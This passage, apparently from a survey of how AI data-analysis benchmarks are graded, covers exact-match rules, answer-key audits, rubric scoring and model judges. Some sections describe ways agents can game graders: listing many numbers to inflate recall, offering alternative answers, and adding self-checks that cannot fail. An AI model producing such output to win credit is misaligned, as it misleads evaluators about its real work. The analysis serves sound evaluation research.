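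The right choice of harness depends on the purpose of the comparison. A team choosing a model for its own software should look at results from a common harness, preferably one similar to its own. A firm buying a finished product should compare the products as sold, including their prices. Finding the most a model can do requires testing it in several harnesses, and the final score should come from new tasks, because choosing the best of several results on the same tasks favours lucky ones. A benchmark that ran each model in both a common harness and its maker's own would help both the team and the firm, and the difference between the scores would show how much the maker's software adds.

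## Grading exact answers, and errors in the answer key

Two runs with the same model, harness and budget can get different scores if their graders follow different rules. The simplest grader is a program that compares the submission with the reference answer. It always gives the same submission the same grade, but someone has to decide in advance which differences it should ignore, and the reference answer may be wrong.

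### Single values

BabelBench grades answers that are a single number, word or list with a matching rule that depends on the data type, and many later benchmarks do something similar. The rules differ mainly in how they treat formatting, order and small numerical errors.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, counts 22245 and 22245.00 as the same number but rejects 0.12 if the reference answer is 0.125. It accepts tied items in a ranking in any order. *DABstep* (2025), a benchmark of 450 multi-step data questions, ignores letter case and the order of items in a list. It also accepts text that is more than about 95% similar to the reference, so an answer with a small typing error can still be marked correct. If similarity means the share of matching characters, text with one wrong character passes only if it is more than 20 characters long. "WPO" would fail against "WP0", but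 a 25-character account code with one wrong letter would pass. The scorer agreed with human judgement on all 75 examples in a check, but its true error rate could still be up to about 5%.

Numeric answers often need a tolerance because sound methods can give slightly different results. In an example from *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on spatial biology data, the reference answer is 1,374,915 cells remaining after filtering, and any count within 50 of that passes. Two careful analysts could differ by a few dozen cells if they applied the same filters in a different order. A tolerance based on such differences is better justified than one round percentage applied to every question.

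Benchmarks also disagree about near misses. Suppose the reference answer is 200, the tolerance is 2, and an agent submits 204:

- Under SpatialBench's rule, it gets nothing.
- *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark of Earth-system data, halves the credit for each further tolerance-width of error, so 204 gets 1/2 and 206 gets 1/4.
- *SkillSmith* (2026) checks answers to the OfficeQA benchmark at tolerances of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. While improving its agent, it uses the share of checks passed as the score. An answer that is 2% off passes two of the five and gets 0.4. (Its main accuracy figures use the 0% setting.)

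Partial credit makes sense for a value estimated from a chart, where a near miss shows that most of the work was right, but less so for an invoice total.

### Whole tables

DataSpace asks for a complete table every time, so its grader has to decide when two tables are the same. Li and colleagues use a rule that ignores the headers and the order of the columns. The grader works in four steps:

1. It counts the rows and columns. If either number differs from the reference, the submission fails.
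2. It tries every possible order of the submitted columns. The widest reference table has six columns, so there are at most 720 orders to try.
3. For each order, it converts the values to a standard form. It rounds numbers to the precision set for that column, puts dates in one format and strips spaces around text. Capital letters still matter.
4. It compares complete rows. Their order counts only if the question asks for one, as 92 of the 410 questions do. Duplicate rows must appear the right number of times.

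In symbols, the submission *Ŷ* is equivalent to the reference *Y* if

there is a column order π such that *V*(*Ŷ*[π]) = *V*(*Y*)

where *V* applies the conversions in step 3 and keeps or discards the row order as in step 4.

As an invented example, take a question that asks for the number of customers and the average spend in each region, to one decimal place. This is the reference answer:

| Region | Customers | Average spend |
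|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 14.3 |
| South | 95 | 12.8 |
| East | 140 | 9.6 |

The unrounded average for North is 14.27. The grader would treat different submissions as follows:

| Submission | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Columns in the order spend, region, customers | Correct | Reordering the columns restores the reference |
| Rows in the order East, North, South | Correct | The question asks for no particular order |
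| 14.27 for North | Correct | It rounds to 14.3 |
| 14.2 for North | Wrong | The agent cut off the last digit instead of rounding |
| An extra column with total spend | Wrong | Four columns instead of three |
| No row for East | Wrong | Two rows instead of three |
| The spend figures for North and South swapped | Wrong | No column order repairs the rows |

A grader that ignores column headers won't fail an agent for writing "Clients" instead of "Customers", but it also can't detect mislabelled columns. If a table should show the percentage of shares held before and after a transfer, an agent that reverses the two labels still passes, because its columns match the reference once they are swapped.

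The rule is otherwise very strict. One wrong cell makes the whole submission wrong, even for the longest reference answer, which has 12,962 rows.

### The right result in the wrong shape

Li and colleagues' audit of Grok 4.5 shows how much this strictness can matter. It classifies 136 of the 138 tasks the model failed by the earliest error the agent didn't correct.

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
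| Right result, submitted with extra or missing columns | 60 |
| Misunderstood which output or rows the question asked for | 17 |
| Misunderstood a condition or an ordering | 14 |
| Right result, with the format, precision or rows altered on submission | 11 |
| Misread or misinterpreted the contents of a file | 21 |
| Chose the wrong source | 3 |
| Calculated wrongly | 5 |
| Ran out of actions or did not submit | 5 |

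The first two causes both produce a table with the wrong layout and together account for 77 failures (56.6%). Mistakes in finding the right file or doing the arithmetic account for eight.

DataSpace may partly measure how well agents follow an output format. In 60 tasks, Grok 4.5 had the needed result but lost the point because of its columns. Counting those submissions would have raised its score from 66.3% to 81.0%. Many readers wouldn't mind an extra column, such as one naming each fund.

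On the opposite interpretation, a result in the wrong shape is unusable. Some questions specify what to return. The one about frozen shares, for example, asks for the shareholder, the shares involved, the start date and the end date. If another program loads the file for the next step of an analysis, an unexpected column can break that program or end up in the wrong place. A missing column is worse, because part of the answer isn't there.

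The published counts don't show which interpretation is right, because they put extra and missing columns in one category. Extra columns support the first interpretation and missing ones the second. A second score that accepts extra columns would separate them, but it would need a limit. Otherwise, an agent could submit a column for each of two possible formulas and get the point if either was right.

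A tendency to add extra columns might also explain why Claude Sonnet 5 did so much worse on questions with one-column answers than on the rest. An agent that always puts a name next to the requested number would fail most of those questions. Nobody has published an audit of Claude's failures that could confirm this.

Every cause of failure listed in the audit is an error by the agent. The audit has no category for an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer, although either could make a good submission look like a failure.

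### Faults in the grading program

A scoring program can misgrade answers even when the reference answer is right. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found an extreme case in a set of 96 text-only tax questions with no data files. The scorer deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the reference was $259,487.

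The same scorer had a second fault. It accepted a number *p* for a reference *r* if

|*p* / (*r* + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

When *r* is 0, the left side is 1 for *p* = 0 and 9 for *p* = 1, so no whole number can pass, not even the correct answer, 0. Four of the reference answers were 0. Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and rescored the same responses from three models. Each model's accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and the model that had led by one answer came last.

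Faults can also make a grader too lenient. In an office task from another benchmark, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals but the wrong budget decision, and the grader gave these replies full credit.

A score of 8 out of 96 is low enough to make people suspicious. Smaller faults and errors in the reference answers are harder to notice because the scores still look plausible.

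### Four audits of questions and answers

Researchers published at least four larger audits of questions and reference answers in 2026. The broadest, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including all of DABstep. For each task, the model had to imagine five experienced developers who see only the instructions, then judge whether most of them could produce an answer the grader accepts. An issue is major if no amount of expertise would be enough, and minor if an expert could work out the intended answer with some effort.

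In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark in which a system turns a question into a database query. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 tested each reference query against the database and reported possible errors. Human experts then checked every report and looked for similar errors elsewhere.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark in which agents load data from several sources into a warehouse and build new tables there. Claude Opus 4.5 diagnosed each column that did not match its reference, and a data engineer reviewed all the diagnoses.

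In the fourth audit, *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) revised a set of 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs. The answers may be in the text, a table, a chart or a figure.

| Audit | Material | Tasks examined | Faults found | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, DABstep part | Data files and text documents | All 450 | 120 tasks with a major issue, 107 with only minor ones | Average score about 12.8 points higher without the flagged tasks |
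| Jin and colleagues | Databases | All 498 in an official BIRD subset | 263 (52.8%) | 16 systems moved by five ranks on average |
| Zanoli and colleagues | Databases and tables | 81 that one agent failed | 67 (82.7%) | Score rose from 22.66% to 32.51% |
| Zhang | PDFs with charts and figures | Mainly questions that one system got wrong | 106 corrected, out of 1,082 | No before-and-after scores |

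There is less evidence on images than on databases. It comes from Zhang's audit and from 37 multimodal benchmarks in the collection that Wang and colleagues inspected. Claude found major issues in 24.7% of the tasks in those benchmarks, close to the 25.7% for all tasks in the collection. Among tests of chart reading, it found them in 3 of 200 tasks in ChartMuseum and 60 of 200 in InfoChartQA. GDPval, the workplace benchmark on which viewing images made no measurable difference, had major issues in 80 of its 220 tasks. The collection doesn't include BabelBench, DataSpace or MKA.

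### What the errors look like

Many errors in database benchmarks come from misunderstanding the data. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. Another asks for the slowest lap in a race, but its reference query sorts the times as text, which can put them in the wrong order.

Answer-key errors in questions about documents and charts often start with a person misreading the page, as a model might. Zhang found a reference answer of 17 for a table with 15 entries, because someone had counted two-line cells twice. Other wrong answers came from an adjacent row or the wrong gridline of a chart. Ten questions were about a document that wasn't in the collection, because a different PDF had its file name.

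Zanoli and colleagues attributed 218 of 660 mismatched columns in ELT-Bench to faults in the benchmark, mostly in its grading. In 156 of the 218, they judged the agent's values equivalent to the reference values, but the grading program rejected them. For example, the agent gave the growth of Aruba's economy as 0.0441, while the reference value was 4.41, in per cent. The task asked only for the "growth rate", and all 178 countries with a value failed in the same way. DataSpace's grader would also reject 0.0441 if the reviewers had set that column to percentage points, so it relies on the question to make the unit clear.

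Some errors have no obvious correction. One ELT-Bench column marks posts by "the most influential user", but the reference values fit only if that means users with a reputation of exactly 995, who rank about 306th. Three engineers independently wrote queries for the 30 columns with errors of this kind, and pairs of them agreed on an average of only 58% of the columns. Zanoli and colleagues therefore removed these columns instead of correcting them.

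### How far to trust the error rates

The rates in the table aren't comparable. Jin and colleagues count an ambiguous question as an error, so their 52.8% doesn't mean half the reference answers are wrong. When they corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, they changed 48 and rewrote the reference query in 41. That is still a very high rate for a benchmark whose makers used double-blind annotation and expert review.

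The 82.7% for ELT-Bench covers only tasks that an agent had failed, and it counts a task as faulty if even one column is faulty. In 55 of the 67 faulty tasks, the agent had also made mistakes, so correcting the benchmark raised the score by only about ten percentage points, from 46 to 66 of the 203 tables. The looser grading program alone would have raised it to 61 tables, and removing the doubtful columns alone would have raised it to 50.

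The evidence of errors in DABstep comes from a model, and some of its findings are probably wrong. Human reviewers checked 56 major issues from 12 other benchmarks and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partial agreement. If the 73% rate also held for DABstep, about 88 of its 120 major issues would be real, or a fifth of the benchmark.

The 12.8-point rise on DABstep is harder to interpret. It comes from a second audit, in which Claude could also read records of agents' runs, and it means only that agents did worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest. That could be because the flagged tasks were faulty or because they were hard. Wang and colleagues checked whether Claude was just flagging tasks that agents had failed. On most of the benchmarks they compared, it also flagged a good number that agents had passed, which is somewhat reassuring. They published new rankings only for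 two coding benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the ranking on DABstep would change.

BIRD gives the best evidence on how these errors affect rankings, because Jin and colleagues ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of their 100 sampled questions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 systems. Part of the change has causes other than errors in the answer key. The corrections also reworded 19 questions and changed the background information for 17, so the systems were partly answering clearer questions. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points can also move a system past several others.

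Two experts review each DataSpace task, which protects it against errors better than many benchmarks. But its reference answers come from the queries of older text-to-SQL benchmarks, and Jin and colleagues found many errors in material of this kind. An error that both reviewers missed would carry over into the new task.

### Why errors matter more near the top

Suppose that a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, and that an agent answers a share *a* of all questions correctly. If its correct answers are spread evenly and it never matches a wrong reference, its score is

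*S* = *a*(1 − *e*)

With *e* = 10%, a weak agent that answers 20% of the questions correctly scores 18%, so answer-key errors lower its score by two points. An agent that answers 95% correctly scores 85.5%, a loss of almost ten points. These errors account for about 2% of the weak agent's apparent failures but 66% of the strong agent's. No agent can score above 90% without repeating the benchmark's mistakes. Zhang points out that someone who sees only the scores can't tell this ceiling from a limit of the models.

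An agent can even outrank a better one by repeating the annotators' mistakes. Suppose that a second agent answers only 90% of the sound questions correctly, but makes the same error as the annotators on half of the faulty ones. It gets 81 percentage points from the sound questions and 5 from the faulty ones, and its total of 86% puts it ahead of the better agent. Something like this happened on BIRD, where SFT CodeS-15B was marked right on two questions because it counted duplicates, as the reference queries did. It lost both after the correction.

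All six models failed 76 of the 410 tasks in DataSpace. Some of these tasks are surely just hard, but any wrong reference answers would also be concentrated among them, because a wrong reference causes correct answers to be marked wrong. Wang and colleagues report an average cost of about 60 cents per task for an automated audit, so auditing those 76 would cost less than $50. Outsiders can't audit all 76, because Li and colleagues withhold the answers to 350 tasks to protect the test.

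### The bias from auditing only failures

An audit naturally starts with the tasks that a good agent failed, because errors are most visible there. Zanoli and colleagues and Zhang both worked mainly this way. This method finds good answers that the benchmark rejected, but it misses bad answers that the benchmark accepted, because those count as successes and nobody checks them. Corrections from such an audit therefore raise the score.

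Jin and colleagues' corrections to a random sample of 100 questions show how large this bias can be. After the corrections, systems gained credit for an average of 16.4 questions and lost it for 8.0, for a net gain of 8.4 points. If the team had checked and corrected only the failures, the apparent gain would have been 16.4 points, about twice as large. Four of the 16 systems scored lower after the full correction.

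On ELT-Bench, by contrast, the corrections could hardly have lowered a score, because they either removed columns or made the grading more lenient. Zanoli and colleagues had engineers compare 15 columns that the original program had accepted, and all 15 matched the reference. But 15 is a small sample, and the check couldn't reveal cases where the agent and the reference had the same error.

An audit based on one agent's failures could also favour that agent, since it fixes the errors that lowered its score. This doesn't seem to have happened on ELT-Bench. A second agent, whose failures nobody had audited, gained 12.3 points, compared with 9.9 for the first. But both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an agent using a different model might have gained less.

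A random sample that includes passed tasks avoids both problems and gives an error rate for the whole benchmark. Zhang acknowledges that the overall error rate for the PDF questions is still unknown. Xiao and Cai explain that researchers can regrade old submissions after correcting an answer or grading rule, but they need to rerun the agents after rewording a question, because the agents never saw the new wording.

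## Grading reports and files with rubrics and model judges

A program can compare a submitted table with a reference table, but it can't grade a report this way. Two good reports on the same data may have different layouts, charts and wording, and two sound workbooks may calculate the same total in different ways. Most MKA tasks ask for files like these.

One way to grade such files is to show experts two of them and ask which is better. OpenAI mainly grades GDPval this way. Experts can recognise quality that is hard to define, but they have to compare files again for every new model. The alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one at a time, such as whether a report gives the right total cost. A benchmark can have thousands of criteria, so the grader is usually another model, called a model judge.

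### One misread chart, several lost criteria

An MKA rubric has 71 criteria on average. Each has a weight *w* from 1 to 5, and the judge gives it a verdict *s*, which is 1 if the agent's work meets the criterion and 0 if not. The score for a task is the weighted satisfaction rate (WSR):

WSR = Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

A model's overall score is the average over all tasks.

In an invented example, an agent has to recommend which of three shops to close, using a chart of their monthly rents and a workbook of their monthly profits before rent. After rent, North makes £4,000, East £3,000 and South £1,000, so South should close. The agent misreads South's rent as £3,000 instead of £8,000 but does everything else correctly. It therefore calculates South's profit after rent as £6,000 and recommends closing East.

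| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives South's rent as £8,000 | 4 | No |
| Gives South's profit after rent as £1,000 | 3 | No |
| Ranks the shops North, East, South | 3 | No |
| Recommends closing South | 5 | No |
| Gives the correct profits for North and East | 3 | Yes |
| Uses the current year's profit figures | 3 | Yes |
| Includes a bar chart | 2 | Yes |
| Fits on one page | 1 | Yes |

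The agent meets criteria worth 9 of the 24 points, so it scores 37.5%. It loses the other 15 points because of a single mistake. Without the three criteria that depend on the misread rent, its score would be 9/13, or 69%.

Which figure is fairer depends on the purpose. A low score is a reasonable description of the report, because the shop owner gets bad advice. If the score is meant to measure the agent's skill, though, it counts one error four times. Singh and colleagues recorded such dependencies for 29.5% of MKA's criteria but don't use them in the score.

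Partial credit can also be too generous. An agent that correctly reads the chart and ranks the shops but then recommends closing East would get 19/24, or 79%, although its advice is just as bad.

Similarly, in MKA's road-inspection task, the agent without the image viewer missed all the unlisted damage, which was the main thing it had to find. It still met 64.7% of the weighted criteria, compared with 96.0% when it could view the photographs.

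### A judge that opens the files

MKA's judge is an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It runs in a separate sandbox, where it can execute code and view images but can't search the web. It receives the task's instructions, the rubric, and the files and final message from the agent being graded.

The judge needs both tools because each shows what the other misses. Extracting the text of a slide deck loses its charts and layout. Turning a workbook into page images hides the formulas and may cut off a wide table. The judge is therefore told to render documents as images, export each sheet of a workbook as a CSV file, and inspect the formulas where necessary.

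Its instructions also cover software quirks. For example, a common Python library returns nothing for a formula if no spreadsheet program has calculated and saved the result. A careless judge would report a total as missing, so the instructions require it to calculate the value or render the sheet first. The judge must write its reasons before each verdict.

To check the judge, Singh and colleagues had three experts grade one deliverable from each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had made it. The judge agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts, while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Singh and colleagues attribute the unusually close agreement among the experts to the criteria, which mostly require specific values, fields and formats.

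That makes the grading reliable, but a false statement that no criterion mentions won't change a report's score. The judge can't easily catch such a statement either, because it never receives the input files.

When the judge made mistakes, it was more often lenient. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts had passed. Some of the wrongly passed answers contained the right value only as an alternative to the one the agent had chosen, so an agent could benefit from listing several possible answers.

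These rates show roughly how the judge's errors affect a score. If an agent really meets a share *p* of the criteria, the expected score is

*S* = 0.979*p* + 0.071(1 − *p*)

An agent that meets 50% of the criteria would score 52.5%, and one that meets 90% would score 88.8%, so a true lead of ten points would shrink to about nine. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every agent and criterion, which the study can't establish. The study concentrated on criteria with weights of 3 to 5, so the judge may be more or less accurate on minor formatting checks.

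### Easy and hard criteria

Experts wrote criteria for every requirement, including basic ones that most models meet. To identify the basic ones, Singh and colleagues ran four earlier or smaller models three times on each task. They classed a criterion as easy if all four models met it in at least two of their three runs, and as hard otherwise. This gave 6,396 easy criteria and 7,888 hard ones, and the headline score uses only the hard ones.

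| Model | Hard criteria (%) | All criteria (%) | Easy criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.56 | 73.26 | 95.71 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.34 | 71.89 | 96.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.01 | 70.98 | 95.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.24 | 69.34 | 95.17 |

Claude Fable 5.2 therefore has a headline score of 56.6%, although its files met 73.3% of the weighted criteria. The split also makes differences between models look larger. Fable leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.3 points on the hard criteria but by only 3.9 on all criteria, because the two score almost the same on the easy ones.

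A criterion counts as "hard" even if three of the four earlier models met it every time, so the weakest model on the panel has a lot of influence over which criteria are in this group. A stronger panel would have moved more criteria into the easy group, and the headline scores would probably have been lower with no change in the agents' work.

The choice of panel might also affect the ranking. None of the four models in the table was on the panel, which avoids the most obvious bias. But two of its members were Gemini models, so the hard group may contain more of the criteria that Gemini models tend to fail. If Gemini 4 Carbon shares some of these weaknesses, the split puts it at a disadvantage. The score on all criteria doesn't depend on the split, and it gives the same order.

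### Partial credit or all or nothing

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) uses a much stricter rule, under which an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the request's rubric. The benchmark has 70 requests, each about one workbook or CSV file, and the agent replies in text. The rubrics contain 791 criteria, about 11 per request. The best of 20 configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median configuration passed 19.3%.

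A request for a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks" shows why the rule is so strict. These are leases whose rent discount is about to end or that the tenant can soon leave. Nine leases qualify, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed only the six with discounts ending. The other three qualify only through a break clause, and those clauses are on a separate sheet, where a filter hides one of them.

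The model's table was missing a third of the leases, so a rent forecast based on it would be wrong. A reader would have no reason to suspect the omission, because every lease in the table belonged there.

GDP.xlsx tests for this directly. Completeness criteria require every item in a set, and exclusivity criteria forbid any others. More than half of the rubrics (39) contain both. The judge can also open the workbook to check what the agent wrote, which MKA's judge can't do.

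Partial credit would have penalized such omissions much less. In another request, GPT-6 Astra found three of the eight codes that a medical form uses for housebound patients. It met four of the seven criteria, which would be a score of 57% with partial credit.

Partial scores can also start well above zero. Many GDP.xlsx criteria require the agent to avoid a particular mistake, or apply only if the answer mentions something, so an empty answer would meet 263 of the 791 criteria (33%).

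Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) report an even higher starting score in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. In their test, agents build financial models in a workbook that already contains the inputs and instructions. An agent that returned this workbook unchanged would usually score about 50%.

Strict grading can hide useful work. One task from Poeltl and colleagues requires a company's daily accounts over ten years, a valuation, and answers to 130 questions. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Cowork product, was the only agent to answer all 130 correctly, but it failed the task because its workbook had fixed dates and broke when key inputs changed substantially. Another agent built only a monthly approximation and also failed, so the two count the same in the pass rate.

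Strict scores also depend heavily on rubric length. An agent that meets each criterion with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, would meet all 11 criteria of a typical GDP.xlsx rubric 40% of the time, but all 71 criteria of an average MKA rubric only 0.3% of the time. The gap between GDP.xlsx's 38.3% and MKA's 73.3% therefore does not show which test is harder.

The judge's errors also add up over a long rubric. MKA's judge wrongly fails 2.1% of the criteria that experts pass. If these errors were independent, a perfect file with 71 criteria would pass all of them only 0.979⁷¹ = 22% of the time. This is a good reason for Singh and colleagues not to publish an all-or-nothing score.

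Poeltl and colleagues compromise by sorting their 129 criteria into four levels of importance and allowing one to three violations at each level, but the final calculations must be correct. Their judge wrongly reports a violation 1.8% of the time, so a perfect workbook would pass only about 14% of the time without this tolerance, compared with 94.6% with it. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, still passed only 16% of the 101 tasks.

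### Choosing tasks that models had failed

GDP.xlsx's scores are low partly because each expert started from a piece of work that leading AI models had got wrong. This is an efficient way to find difficult tasks, but it leaves out work that models already did well, so Gemini 4 Argon's score of 38.3% probably understates how often it can answer a typical question about a workbook.

MKA also uses earlier models' failures to choose which criteria count toward its headline score, but only after experts have written the tasks. It publishes the score on all criteria as well, so readers can see the effect of the selection. GDP.xlsx has no matching set of ordinary requests, so the size of the effect of its selection is unknown.

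### A formula that rewards long lists

DataCrossBench, the benchmark of 200 tasks that Qi and colleagues built backwards from published reports, grades written findings with a mixture of formulas and a model judge:

*S* = 0.30 × factuality + 0.25 × completeness + 0.20 × logic + 0.25 × insight

Half of the factuality score comes from matching numbers. The grader extracts the set of numbers in the agent's findings, *N*(pred), and the set in the reference findings, *N*(ref), then calculates

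*S*(num) = |*N*(pred) ∩ *N*(ref)| / |*N*(ref)|

This score is the share of the reference numbers that the agent found, so wrong or irrelevant numbers in the report don't lower it.

Suppose the reference findings contain ten numbers. One agent writes a short report with eight numbers, seven of which match. A second agent prints 500 numbers, including every subtotal it can calculate, and all ten reference numbers are among them. A common alternative measure, F1, combines the share of reference numbers found (recall, *r*) with the share of reported numbers that match (precision, *p*), as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*).

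| Report | Numbers given | Matches | DataCrossBench number score | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short report | 8 | 7 | 0.70 | 87.5% | 0.78 |
| Long list | 500 | 10 | 1.00 | 2% | 0.04 |

The long list gets full marks for numbers, even though 98% of it is wrong or irrelevant. Number matching makes up 15% of the total score, so the list gains 0.045 points over the short report. That is more than twice the gap between GPT-4o (0.380) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.360) in the published results.

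The completeness score has the same weakness. For each reference finding, the grader compares numerical representations of the texts to find the most similar statement in the agent's report, so adding a statement can raise the score but never lower it. Together, the two parts make up 40% of the total.

GPT-4o assigns the remaining 60% as judge, and it may well mark down a report full of irrelevant figures. Qi and colleagues do not report that any system exploited the formula. But a system that writes more still has an advantage, even if nobody intended it, and replacing the number score with F1 would remove much of that advantage.

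The judging also has a possible conflict. The highest-scoring system was the team's own, which uses GPT-4o as its backbone, so GPT-4o graded its own output.

### Right numbers without formulas

A workbook can contain all the right numbers and still be poor work. If the agent multiplies price by quantity elsewhere and types the result into a cell instead of entering a formula, the cell won't update when somebody changes the price.

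Using formulas matters a lot in finance, where managers often test a model by changing its assumptions. They might ask what an acquisition would be worth if sales grew by 2% a year instead of 5%. If the analyst typed in the results instead, the workbook can't recalculate them, and nobody can trace how the analyst reached them.

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building complete financial workbooks, with separate criteria for accuracy, formulas and format. Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and ChatGPT Pro all tended to type in values where formulas were needed, though the values were usually correct. Yen and colleagues infer that these agents could do the calculation in another environment but didn't write it as spreadsheet formulas.

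In one case, Claude's web version filled the output columns of a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows of pasted results. MBABench's judge failed the workbook because its logic was impossible to audit. A grader that compared values, like DataSpace's, would have accepted the results.

The judge also caught an error that did not affect the answer. An agent had to sum figures over a moving four-quarter window but shifted the window by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the result still matched the expected value, but the same formula would have given a wrong result with different inputs.

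Typed-in values do no harm in a table that somebody will paste into a report, but they can make a spreadsheet model unusable for colleagues who need to revise it. A rubric therefore has to reflect how people will use the file.

Even a rubric that covers a workbook's structure can reward work that only looks careful. Poeltl and colleagues found that agents often add checks that can't fail. On one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the last five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, as an average always does. A criterion that required only that the workbook contain checks would count this as a success.

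### Grading charts and large files

*AIDABENCH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) has 603 tasks that require an answer, a chart or a spreadsheet, and it uses a different grader for each kind of output.

For charts, a judge looks at the finished image and works through two checklists. One covers the correctness of the data and is specific to the task. The other has eight general points about readability, such as clear labels and suitable colours. The score is

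*S* = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × readability

A tidy chart with entirely wrong data would therefore get 0.3. The judge counts any point it can't verify from the image as not met.

It was important for the grader to look at the image. Of the charts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong, 84% had garbled non-English text, which a grader that inspected only the code could easily miss. The high share also suggests that the chart score partly measures whether an agent checks its fonts.

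For spreadsheets, the judge compares the agent's file with a reference file in three stages, and stops as soon as it finds a serious error:

1. It compares the structure, such as the sheets, columns and data types. Extra columns are acceptable unless the task prescribes an exact layout, so an agent could pass here with a table that DataSpace would reject.
2. It compares the contents. If a sheet is large, it checks only samples, by default 30 rows each from the beginning, middle and end, and 30 chosen at random.
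3. It checks points specific to the task, such as whether the agent removed duplicates or calculated the right totals.

Sampling saves time but can miss rare errors. For a sheet with 10,000 rows, the judge's sample would include about 120. If 100 scattered rows were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 70% of the time. With ten wrong rows the chance falls to 11%, and with one it is about 1%. The third stage may catch some of these errors if they make a total wrong. A program like DataSpace's avoids the problem by comparing every row.

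### Checking the judges

All of these scores depend on judges that make mistakes. Most of the teams checked their judge against human experts, but in ways that make the results hard to compare.

| Test | Judge | What experts graded | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | GPT-6 Luna | One file from each of 50 tasks | 96.2% of verdicts |
| Poeltl and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 workbooks, 1,152 verdicts | 96.4% of verdicts |
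| MBABench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 408 verdicts | 92% of verdicts |
| AIDABench | A different model for each output type | Number not stated | Over 95% for answers and spreadsheets, over 90% for charts |
| *DSAEval* | Average of GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 641 outputs from one agent | Correlation of 0.87 between scores |

A judge can agree with experts on most criteria simply because most criteria are met. The error rates that Poeltl and colleagues report imply that about a fifth of the criteria in their comparison were violated, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the experts about 81% of the time. The share of violations that a judge misses is more informative. Their judge missed 11.1%, so the true share of acceptable workbooks is probably below the published pass rates, as they acknowledge.

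Planting errors is another useful way to test a judge, because the researchers know exactly what is wrong. Yen and colleagues inserted 54 errors into correct workbooks, and their judge found 50. It caught all five cases of typed-in values but missed both errors in absolute references, which keep a formula pointing at the same cell when someone copies it.

The judges in *DSAEval* have a harder task because they give scores from 0 to 10 instead of checking specific facts. They grade the agent's reasoning (weighted 30%), code (30%) and results (40%). Three doctoral students graded all 641 outputs of Gemini 3 Pro, and the team compared their consensus scores with those of three candidate judges. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had a mean squared error of 4.53, about five times that of the other two, so the team dropped it and averaged the other two judges' scores. This average differed from the human score by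 0.36 points on a typical task.

This is a thorough check of one agent, but a ranking is reliable only if the judges apply the same standard to all 13. The top three agents scored 8.16, 7.91 and 7.71, so a bias of half a point towards one of them could change the order. Two of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are also closely related to the judge models. The judges' separate rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.95), which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out one that both judges share, such as a tendency to score longer reports higher.

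Singh and colleagues chose a judge from outside the Gemini family to avoid favouring Google's own model. They see no sign that the judge, a GPT model, prefers its own family, because GPT-6 Astra came last. This is weak evidence, since Astra might have come last by a larger margin under another judge.

Poeltl and colleagues tested more directly whether judges favour agents from their own model family. They regraded 303 workbooks with Claude Fable 5.1 in place of GPT-5.6 Sol. A GPT agent led a Claude agent by 11.28 points under the GPT judge and 11.58 under the Claude judge, so neither judge seems to have favoured its own family.

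AIDABench has no such test, although it has a greater need for one, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the spreadsheets and also came first at making them. It got 49.4% correct on the first attempt, compared with 48.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. That lead is three of about 261 tasks, so even a slight bias toward its own output could explain it.

Changing the judge can also shift every score. Fable 5.1 scored the same workbooks 1.9 points lower on average than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A benchmark that switches to a newer, stricter judge therefore has to regrade old submissions, or models tested later will appear slightly worse than they are.

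## Repeated runs and the uncertainty of rankings

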